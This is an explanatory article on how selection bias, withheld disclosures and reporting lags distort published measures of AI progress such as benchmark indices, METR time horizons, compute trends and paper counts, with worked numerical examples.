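# Selection bias in measures of AI progress built from papers, preprints and benchmarks

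## How is AI progress measured from the public record, and where does selection enter?

Measures of AI progress quantify how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. Most are publication-based, meaning they are computed from the papers, model reports, test scores and training details that companies and researchers publish. People generally use these measures to learn about the frontier, the most capable systems in existence at a given date, but the published material covers only the systems that somebody chose to describe. This can cause selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a sample differ systematically from those outside it.

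Governments as well as forecasters have an interest in this. In *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) urged governments to build systems for monitoring AI publications, arguing that most were losing their understanding of the technology just as companies began to deploy it widely. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

### The main measures

The simplest measures are counts. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), found that English-language AI publications in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. It also counted 95 "notable" AI models for 2025. The model count comes from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in machine learning. Its staff mark a model as notable if it was expensive to train, highly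 cited, widely used, historically important or the best of its time at some task.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts its growth at 4.4 times a year since 2010, a doubling roughly every six months. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, so a result that needed six units of compute one year would need one the next. The estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

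A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark record is the best score anyone has published on it by a given date. Records make short series, because models often reach the top of a benchmark within a few years or even months. A capability index gets round this by joining many benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

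score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark, α_b a slope, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can then stand on one scale, provided that enough other models link their tests.

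Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Expected scores rise more steeply with the index on some benchmarks than on others. To go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, a model needs about 35 index points on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, but only about 13 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

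Time horizons measure AI progress in human working time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR's original data showed the frontier horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with new tasks, the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

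### Four filters between a system and the record

Before outsiders can use a new language model as a data point, somebody has to build it, test it, report on it and enter it in a database.

An AI company rarely builds just one candidate model. Engineers drop training runs that fail and designs that disappoint. These runs also used compute, and they contain information about how reliably compute produces capability, but the company almost never publishes them. An analyst who plots capability against compute therefore mostly sees runs that worked.

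The company then picks some of the tests, and outside evaluators pick others once they can use the model. Evaluators have limited time, so they focus on the systems that attract the most interest. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff said that they prioritize frontier models and cover smaller ones less consistently. METR's measurements likewise cover what it calls "public frontier language models". Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected systems and found METR horizons for 26 closed models (available only through the developer's service) and for none of the 35 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download). A smaller or open model may therefore be missing from a trend because nobody ran the test on it.

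The company has the most discretion over reporting. It can keep the whole system for internal use and report nothing. If it announces the model, it still decides which scores to publish and under what conditions. Costa explains that a score depends not only on the model but also on the version of the benchmark, the prompting method or agent software, the amount of computing allowed for each answer, the judge and the date. Each of these is a choice, and readers usually see one combination out of many. Companies can also leave out whole subjects. Stanford HAI observes that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on tests of responsible AI. Companies decide separately which training details to disclose, and the leading ones now disclose fewer than they did.

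Independent testing weakens this filter but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the ECI. Epoch runs 13 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own figures for 14, mostly older tests. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different levels of "thinking effort", Epoch keeps the highest because it wants the upper end of what each model can do. That aim is reasonable, but it means the index includes some selection of best results, which Epoch discloses.

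Finally, someone has to find the model and record it. *Inclusion*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, requires reliable documentation that a model exists, which excludes secret models. Epoch tries to add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. When a model family has many versions, the database favours the one that used the most compute. Epoch's pages also differ on how many citations make a model notable on citations alone. *Inclusion* requires over 5,000, whereas the general overview still gives 1,000.

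These rules affect the newest data most. Stanford HAI copied the database on 12 February 2026 and found fewer notable models for 2025 than for 2024. The report warns that the collection is "not a census" and that later additions change the yearly totals. The copy was made six weeks after the year ended, and some entries arrive months late, so delayed data entry may explain part of a small decline.

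A model can also be in the database with most of its fields empty. Epoch AI's *Records* gives training compute for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%, and parameter counts for 64%. To enter the index, a model also needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. A very weak model fails this requirement because it scores near zero on every benchmark, and a very strong one could fail because its scores are too high. This requirement is probably one of the milder filters, because Ho and colleagues varied a similar cut-off on the number of benchmarks per model and their results changed little.

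Missing data shrinks the sample further when an analysis needs two columns at once. Costa had training compute for 43 of the 62 systems and a METR horizon for 26, but both for only seven. He chose the sample by hand for the purpose, so these percentages do not carry over to AI models in general. But a study of how compute drives capability can use only the systems that have both values, and there can be very few of them even when each column looks well filled.

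### When a gap in the data does harm

Whether a gap in the data matters depends on why the value is missing. A man who weighs himself every morning to find his average weight might often sleep late on Sundays and skip the scale. He may be heavier on Sundays than on other days, but he knows which days were Sundays, and the Sunday readings he did take are typical of Sundays. He can get the right average by averaging the Sunday readings separately and counting the result as one day in seven. Statisticians call such data missing at random. The name is a little misleading, since the gaps do follow a pattern. It means that after accounting for the recorded information (here the day of the week), the chance of a gap no longer depends on the missing value.

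Now suppose he skips the scale on mornings after a large dinner because he expects not to like the result. If he weighs 80 kg on five ordinary days and 81.5 kg on the two others, his log averages 80.0 kg, but his true average is 80.4 kg. The log doesn't reveal the error, and more weeks of the same habit don't reduce it. These data are missing not at random, which means that whether a value is missing depends on what it would have been.

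In Costa's sample, compute figures exist for all 35 open-weight systems but are missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones. He judges the gaps "unlikely to be ignorable", since disclosure varies with the type of access, the developer's habits and the date. But an analyst can record all three, and if they fully explained the gaps, the data would still be missing at random. It is plausible, though, that disclosure also depends on the amount of compute itself, which would mean the data are not missing at random. Stanford HAI reports that several of the most resource-intensive recent systems, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times.

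Reweighting also needs some data from each group. The correction for Sundays works only because the man weighed himself on some of them. Costa's sample has no compute figure for any closed model released in 2026, so there is nothing to reweight for those models, whichever kind of missingness applies. An analyst has to bring in a value from elsewhere (imputation), and the result then depends on the assumptions behind that value.

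### What a disclosure lag does to a trend

Some systems enter the record late. Epoch dates a model by its publication, announcement or release, which can come well after the company had the system working. A short derivation gives the effect of this delay on a trend.

Let the true frontier rise steadily at g points a year, so that its level at time t is C(t) = C₀ + gt. Let L(t) be the disclosure lag, which is the time since the true frontier passed the level that the best public system has now. The public frontier is then

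P(t) = C(t − L(t)) = C₀ + g(t − L(t)).

Subtract this from C(t), and the part that the public cannot see is gL(t). Differentiate it, and the growth rate that the public observes is

P′(t) = g(1 − L′(t)),

where L′ is the rate at which the lag itself changes, in months of lag per month on the calendar. If the lag is constant, L′ is zero and the observed growth rate is exactly g. The public curve is the true curve shifted to the right, too low at every date but equally steep.

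Suppose true growth is 15 index points a year, close to recent growth in the ECI. A steady lag of 4 months hides 5 points but leaves the visible slope at 15 points a year. If the lag instead grows from 2 months to 8 over a year, L′ is 6/12, or one half, and the visible slope drops to 7.5 points a year. If the company then releases what it has been holding back, and the lag returns to 2 months over the next three months, the invented figures are as follows.

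| Month | True frontier | Lag | Public frontier | Visible growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2 months | 147.5 | |
| 12 | 165 | 8 months | 155 | 7.5 points in 12 months |
| 15 | 168.75 | 2 months | 166.25 | 11.25 points in 3 months (45 a year) |

An outsider would report a year of slow progress and then a sixfold acceleration. In this example the pace of development never changed.

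Even in ordinary times, the lag rises and falls. The public frontier stands still between releases, so the lag grows by a month every month until a new release cuts it back. The public series therefore rises in steps, and its long-run trend bends when the average lag drifts over many releases. For quantities that grow exponentially, the same reasoning holds on a logarithmic scale, so a lag hides a factor rather than a number of points. If horizons double every 196 days, which is METR's figure for the long-run trend, a lag of 4 months hides a factor of about 1.5.

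The formula gives a rough check on whether a changing lag could explain an observed acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that growth in the ECI frontier nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after it. If true growth was 8 points a year throughout, the lag must have shrunk by ten and a half months in every year after April 2024, and two years of that would require a starting lag of at least 21 months. If true growth was 15 points a year all along, the lag must have lengthened by between five and six months a year for as long as the slower trend lasted. The second case is less extreme, but neither is convincing as the whole explanation. Epoch points instead to the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward), though a changing lag could still account for part of the acceleration.

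Epoch notes that METR's horizons also show an acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. This is some reassurance against quirks of the index, but less against a lag, since both measures depend on when companies make their models public and a burst of releases would raise both. Noise can also look like an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data that contained no accelerations, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and a shifting lag would add to that error.

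### The direction of each distortion

Selective reporting pushes recorded scores up. If a company tries several settings and publishes the best result, the score partly reflects luck, and the model looks better than it would on a fresh test. Withheld systems push the recorded frontier down, because the best public model is at most as good as the best model in existence. There is no reason for these opposite errors to cancel, because selective reporting changes the score of a system in the record, while withholding leaves a system out of it. Either error distorts the measured growth rate only if its size changes over time. For example, if developers inflate their scores more each year, the measured growth rate will be too high.

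Missing training details can bias estimates in either direction. If the missing figures belong to the largest models, a trend drawn through the remaining ones is too flat. Stanford HAI suspects this of reported parameter counts, which have stayed near one trillion for three years. Filling the gaps can produce the opposite error. One method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose compute is known. If a developer had found a much more efficient way to train, its model would reach a high score with less compute, and the method would overestimate how much it used. Overestimating compute makes algorithmic progress look smaller than it is, and underestimating it has the reverse effect. Epoch tells users to leave such estimates out of any analysis that relates benchmarks to compute.

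## What do AI developers withhold, and what do counts of papers then miss?

Companies tell the public a good deal about what their AI models can do, but much less about how they built them. The most detailed record of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers developers of foundation models (large models that other products build on). Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail, such as the compute used in its final training run. The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they are more than a year old.

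### What companies disclose

The index has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, including data, compute, training methods and cost. On average, companies satisfied about nine of them. IBM satisfied all 34, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three, and Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, with an average of 15%. They averaged 26% on compute. Only IBM and Writer, which sells language models to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used.

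Wan and colleagues add that developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. This supports the suspicion that compute figures are not missing at random. But the evidence is limited, because it covers only 13 companies and the estimates for closed models are uncertain.

Companies disclose more about test results. All of them except Midjourney published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the share of test material that also appeared in the training data. Overlap matters for measures of progress because a model can answer a question correctly by remembering it. Companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. Only four of the 13 evaluated risks before release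 and reported the results at release.

Companies also disclose little about what happens after release. On average, they scored 25% for disclosing how people use their models and 29% for disclosing the impact of that use, and none gave detailed statistics on the amount of usage. An analyst who measured progress by how much work AI systems do would therefore have even less information than one who relied on benchmarks.

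Developers show the same preference for sharing results over methods when they release models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. The most common form of access in 2025 was an application programming interface (API), which developers used for 45 of the 95 models. Customers send queries through the API to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Outsiders can run their own benchmarks this way, but they can't count the model's parameters or see how it was trained. The move to APIs therefore damages measures of capability less than measures of what goes into a model.

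### How much of the fall in transparency is real

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that the average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two averages cover different sets of companies, with only nine in both editions, so the fall doesn't by itself show that companies became less open.

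| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The summary gives AI21's fall only as less than 10 points, so the table shows a range. These nine companies lost between 5 and 6 points on average, from about 55 to 49. The 2025 edition added DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), which pulled the average down from 49 to 41. Five companies from the 2024 edition dropped out. They must have averaged more than 60 in 2024, since the nine that stayed averaged about 55 and all 14 averaged 58. About two thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from changes in which companies were scored.

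The remaining 5 or 6 points don't measure secrecy alone either, because the scoring rules also changed. Wan and colleagues kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often with a higher standard. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a broad description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. A company that disclosed as much as the year before could therefore lose points.

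How the index gathered information also changed. In 2024 every company in the index wrote its own report, and many revealed things they had never published. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies contacted (30%) agreed to write one, down from 74% the year before. The index team used public material to compile reports on six others, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. Companies whose reports the team compiled scored about half as high as the rest.

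Those six companies may have scored lower partly because the team found less than they could have disclosed. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on public information, such as open weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The six do seem less open, but the gap is much smaller than on the full index, so the reporting method probably explains a good part of the full-index difference.

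The strongest evidence of a real decline in disclosure comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words) with 6 × 10²³ FLOP of compute. It gave neither figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

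Even in these cases, the index does not directly measure how much data is missing from any particular trend. Meta lost a point on hardware because it gave the type of chip used for Llama 4 but not the number, whereas it had previously disclosed using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It did give the total chip time, 7.38 million hours, which is more useful than the number of chips for estimating training compute. Mistral lost its point for open weights because the index had moved from Mistral 7B, an open model, to Mistral Medium 3, a closed one. That is a change in what the company sells as its best model, and it has larger consequences than an omitted figure. But studies of AI progress rely directly on three of the items in these cases (data size, training compute and technical reports), and companies that used to supply them have stopped.

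Wan and colleagues expect disclosure about training data to improve because the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data, with penalties from August 2026. They see no comparable market pressure to disclose it.

### Why companies withhold

Competition is the reason companies give most openly for withholding information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Companies now routinely give similar reasons. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same standard sentence, which describes the information as proprietary and cites competitive advantage and intellectual property.

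Google gave both competitive and security reasons for not disclosing training compute. It said the figure, together with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data, would help competitors work out its approach and help bad actors reverse-engineer the model. For training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. These security risks are real in principle, but outsiders can't tell how much they influenced Google's decisions, since a company worried only about competitors would withhold the same information. Security concerns also don't always prevent disclosure, as Google and Anthropic both revealed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn that point.

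The evidence on legal exposure is more indirect. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company statements they quote don't mention lawsuits, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because a company that feared being sued over its data would be unlikely to say so in a public report.

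Wan and colleagues also argue that these pressures can't fully explain what companies withhold, since IBM disclosed everything on the list of resources while others disclosed nothing. They conclude that much depends on what each company chooses. That is true, but IBM's example reveals little about what OpenAI or Google would lose by disclosing as much. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want assurances about where the training data came from. A company that spends far more to stay at the frontier has more to hide, and fewer of its customers ask for such assurances.

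### Why companies publish, and the case of Google DeepMind

Companies also have reasons to publish. Nearly every company reports benchmark scores because, according to Wan and colleagues, good scores attract customers and investors. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy and pointedly refers to competitors that trained on pirated data. Papers also bring research laboratories prestige and help them hire.

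Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of conflict between these motives. The laboratory built its reputation on public breakthroughs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to an analysis by the search company Zeta Alpha cited in Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups.

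In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. This reply doesn't contradict the scientists' account, but that account rests on unnamed people, some of whom had left the company.

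An embargo lowers a laboratory's annual paper count only in the first year, while a refusal to publish lowers it every year the policy lasts. Suppose a laboratory finishes 200 papers a year, spread evenly over the months, and from January it holds back 40 a year for six months each. The 20 held-back papers that it finishes after June appear the following year, so the first year's count drops to 180. In the second year another 20 are delayed, but the first 20 appear, and the count returns to 200. If the laboratory instead never publishes 20 of its papers each year, the count stays at 180. After one year, an outsider couldn't tell the two policies apart from the annual count.

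The content of withheld papers may matter more than their number. According to *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, a Sherwood News article that also relays *Financial Times* reporting, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If this is accurate, the published record is short of unfavourable comparisons in general, and models look somewhat better in it than they did to the people who tested them. Nolan adds that commercially valuable techniques also became harder to publish. The methods that contribute most to progress would then be the most likely to be missing.

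This kind of secrecy may make it harder for a laboratory to hire researchers. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical talent. In 2022–23, DeepMind accounted for 49% of the researchers and advanced engineers whose hiring Zeki recorded across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers from competitors, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public.

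The comparison with those two companies suggests that publication now matters less for hiring. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7, although both disclosed almost nothing about how they build their models. DeepMind's ratio was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The transparency index doesn't count research papers, so Anthropic and OpenAI could be secretive about their flagship models and still let staff publish on other subjects. But if the fastest-growing laboratories can recruit without revealing their methods, the need to recruit will do little to keep the published record complete.

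### What counts of papers measure

Counts of papers mostly measure the work of universities. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one from academia. The number of papers can therefore keep rising while the companies that build the most capable systems publish less, and a slowdown in papers wouldn't show that those companies had slowed down.

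Industry's share of the year's 100 most-cited AI publications fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The decline fits the reports about DeepMind and is what one would expect if companies had started to keep their best work to themselves, but the figure exaggerates the change. Stanford HAI counts collaborations between companies and universities separately, and Google alone took part in seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, so companies were involved in more than six. The ranking can also change as newer papers collect citations. These figures don't measure how much research companies have stopped publishing.

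National rankings depend heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |

China is well ahead in the number of papers, but the United States leads on the two most selective measures. The US lead among the top 100 papers has narrowed considerably since 2021, when it had 64 to China's 33. Different rows show which country does more AI research and which builds more leading models, and the first row can't be used to judge how close the two countries are at the frontier.

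Stanford HAI also could not determine the authors' country for 39.3% of the 2024 papers, and it thinks the recent jump in this figure reflects changes in the data that the bibliographic database supplies. When the unknown category grows, the shares of known countries shrink, so part of the apparent 3-point fall in the American share may be an artefact. China's lead over the United States is too big to dismiss in this way, since the United States would draw level only if its share of the unlabelled papers exceeded China's by about 27 percentage points. But India's lead over the United States, 7.55% against 7.29%, is too small to mean much. The count covers only English-language publications, so it probably misses more Chinese work than American work, but it also misses some of the strongest American research because companies keep it secret.

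Counts of notable models avoid some of these problems but still partly depend on papers. One way for a model to enter Epoch AI's list is to be highly cited, and a detailed paper gives other researchers something to cite. When developers release closed models with short announcements instead of papers, fewer of their models will qualify through citations, even if the models are just as important, and more will have to qualify in one of the other ways.

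Citations also take years to accumulate, so a model from late 2025 hasn't had time to pass a threshold in the thousands, as a model from 2022 has. This lowers the counts for the newest years, on top of the delay in data entry. Stanford HAI's chart of access types shows 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Four late additions for 2025 would turn the last decline into a rise. The drop from 119 to 98 is harder to explain by slow data entry, though some models from 2024 may still qualify as their citations grow. These totals therefore don't yet show that companies are developing fewer important models.

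### The compute behind published innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses papers to study how much computing power researchers needed to invent the techniques behind modern language models. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to know whether legal limits on computing power would slow the invention of better algorithms.

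Barnett started with two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, along with three of their predecessors. He listed 36 innovations used in the models' pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For the paper that introduced each innovation, he estimated the total compute of all the experiments, including tests of variants that the researchers didn't adopt, and the capacity of the hardware in operations per second.

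The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main operations, took about 15 times as much compute. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute in total, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing training among many chips, used hardware with nearly 600 times the capacity of the transformer's machine.

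Among the innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the growth. Barnett calculated that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips, a standard high-end chip at the time. He concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

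Every estimate in the study comes from a published success. Barnett warns that papers rarely report failed experiments or early exploration, so his figures are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The figures aren't a lower bound on what an innovation requires, because researchers with less compute might have found it more efficiently. The unreported compute could be large. In IBM's cost breakdown for its small Granite model, the final pretraining run accounts for only a fifth of the total.

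As with a disclosure lag, missing experiments distort the growth rate only if the gap changes over time. Suppose the ratio of actual to published compute doubles from 5 to 10 over three years, which is growth by a factor of 1.26 a year. Since published compute grows by a factor of 2.53 a year, actual compute would grow by a factor of 2.53 × 1.26, or about 3.2. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how this ratio has changed. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out.

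The conclusion about caps is more sensitive to missing experiments. Barnett points out that the curve relating caps to innovations is on a logarithmic scale, so even doubling a cap would make little difference. By the same reasoning, it would matter little if the true figures were twice the published ones, but if they were 50 times as high, many innovations would move above the cap. A researcher working under a cap also has to spend compute on ideas that fail, because nobody knows in advance which ones will end up in a model like Llama 3. The finding that half of the innovations fit under a cap is therefore better read as an optimistic estimate of what researchers could have discovered under it, although greater efficiency would let them discover more.

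The catalogue also leaves out methods that companies kept secret, because it contains only innovations that the developers of open models could read about or invent themselves. Barnett notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic often work at the largest scales and that their internal innovations might have different requirements. If companies are more likely to keep a method secret when it took a lot of compute to develop, the catalogue understates how much compute innovation requires. This is plausible, since competitors would find such a method harder to repeat. But companies could instead be more likely to hide small tricks that competitors could copy in a day.

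Barnett also warns against using the list to compare countries. Developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and five of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, so the Chinese share of the list is probably too high. The absence of the closed American laboratories, which mostly didn't publish their methods as the Chinese companies did, raises that share further.

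A study of this kind also depends on developers continuing to publish. Barnett chose Llama 3 partly because Meta had described its training thoroughly. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, so a researcher extending the catalogue to that model would have little to work from.

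## How do missing training details distort trends in model size and compute?

Developers usually measure an AI model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In Stanford HAI's chart of published parameter counts, the largest models grow steeply until 2022 and then stay near one trillion parameters for three years. Stanford HAI thinks models probably kept growing after 2022, but developers didn't publish the larger counts.

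### How a growing series becomes flat

Suppose the largest model in the world has 0.5 trillion parameters in the first year and doubles in size every year after that. Developers publish the size of any model up to one trillion parameters, but not the sizes of larger ones. From the second year on, somebody releases a one-trillion-parameter model every year. In the fourth year, the largest model has four trillion parameters, but the largest published size is still one trillion.

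| Year | Largest model | Largest model with a published size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

The largest model grew eightfold in three years, but the largest size on record doubled once and then stayed flat. The record would look the same whether the largest model had reached 40 trillion parameters by year 4 or had never passed one trillion. The flat part of the series therefore doesn't show whether, or how much, models grew above the cut-off.

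Real developers don't follow a fixed rule about size, but the recorded trend also flattens if the companies with the largest models stop publishing while others continue. The chart may then be accurate for the companies that still publish, and it misleads only people who read it as a trend for all models.

Some evidence suggests that the largest models have more than one trillion parameters. Stanford HAI takes xAI's Grok 4 to be almost 90 times as large as OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. That implies nearly 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of online notes, the commentator Nesov estimates, without a direct measurement, that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 probably have several trillion each.

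Some of the flattening could still be real. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Companies were short of chips in 2025, and they had found that further training for reasoning improved a model more cheaply than a larger pretraining run. Less compute doesn't necessarily mean fewer parameters, but companies had less reason to build bigger models. It is therefore hard to know how much growth the plateau hides.

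Parameter counts have also become a poorer guide to the resources used to build a model, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Even with a complete record of total sizes, researchers could infer little about how much computing these models needed.

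Training compute avoids this problem, and outsiders can sometimes estimate it without the developer's help. Stanford HAI finds that training compute has kept rising while published parameter counts have stayed flat. But the compute data come from Epoch AI's database, where many values are estimates, some of them based on benchmark scores. Stanford HAI cautions that it can't fully substantiate its recent comparison of American and Chinese training compute, because American developers haven't reported theirs. The reliability of the compute trend therefore depends on how many models have a compute figure and how accurate the estimates are.

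### Costa's audit

Costa wanted to forecast when AI systems would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data couldn't support this without strong assumptions. He instead audited the data, up to 12 August 2026. His 62 systems divide as follows.

| | Compute and METR horizon | Compute only | METR horizon only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
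| All | 7 | 36 | 19 | 62 |

The seven systems with both values are all closed and all from before 2026. Costa draws a line through them but treats it only as a description. Developers also improved their algorithms and data over the same period and let models work longer on each answer, and seven points are too few to separate these causes.

The measurements also come from very few sources. Costa counted 71 quantitative results in his record, mostly benchmark scores with a few field experiments and other estimates. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of them (73.2%), two for each of the 26 systems with a horizon, presumably one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. These results share the same tasks and fitting procedure, so if METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, all 52 results will share that bias. Costa calculates that the record is about as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally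 large sources. Only six of the 71 results appeared in peer-reviewed publications.

Changes to the tests can also distort trends. Costa compared the horizons of seven systems that METR measured both before and after it revised its tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old ones was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so if one model's horizon was twice as long as another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series without a correction could mistake this stretching for faster progress. But the interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no stretching, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

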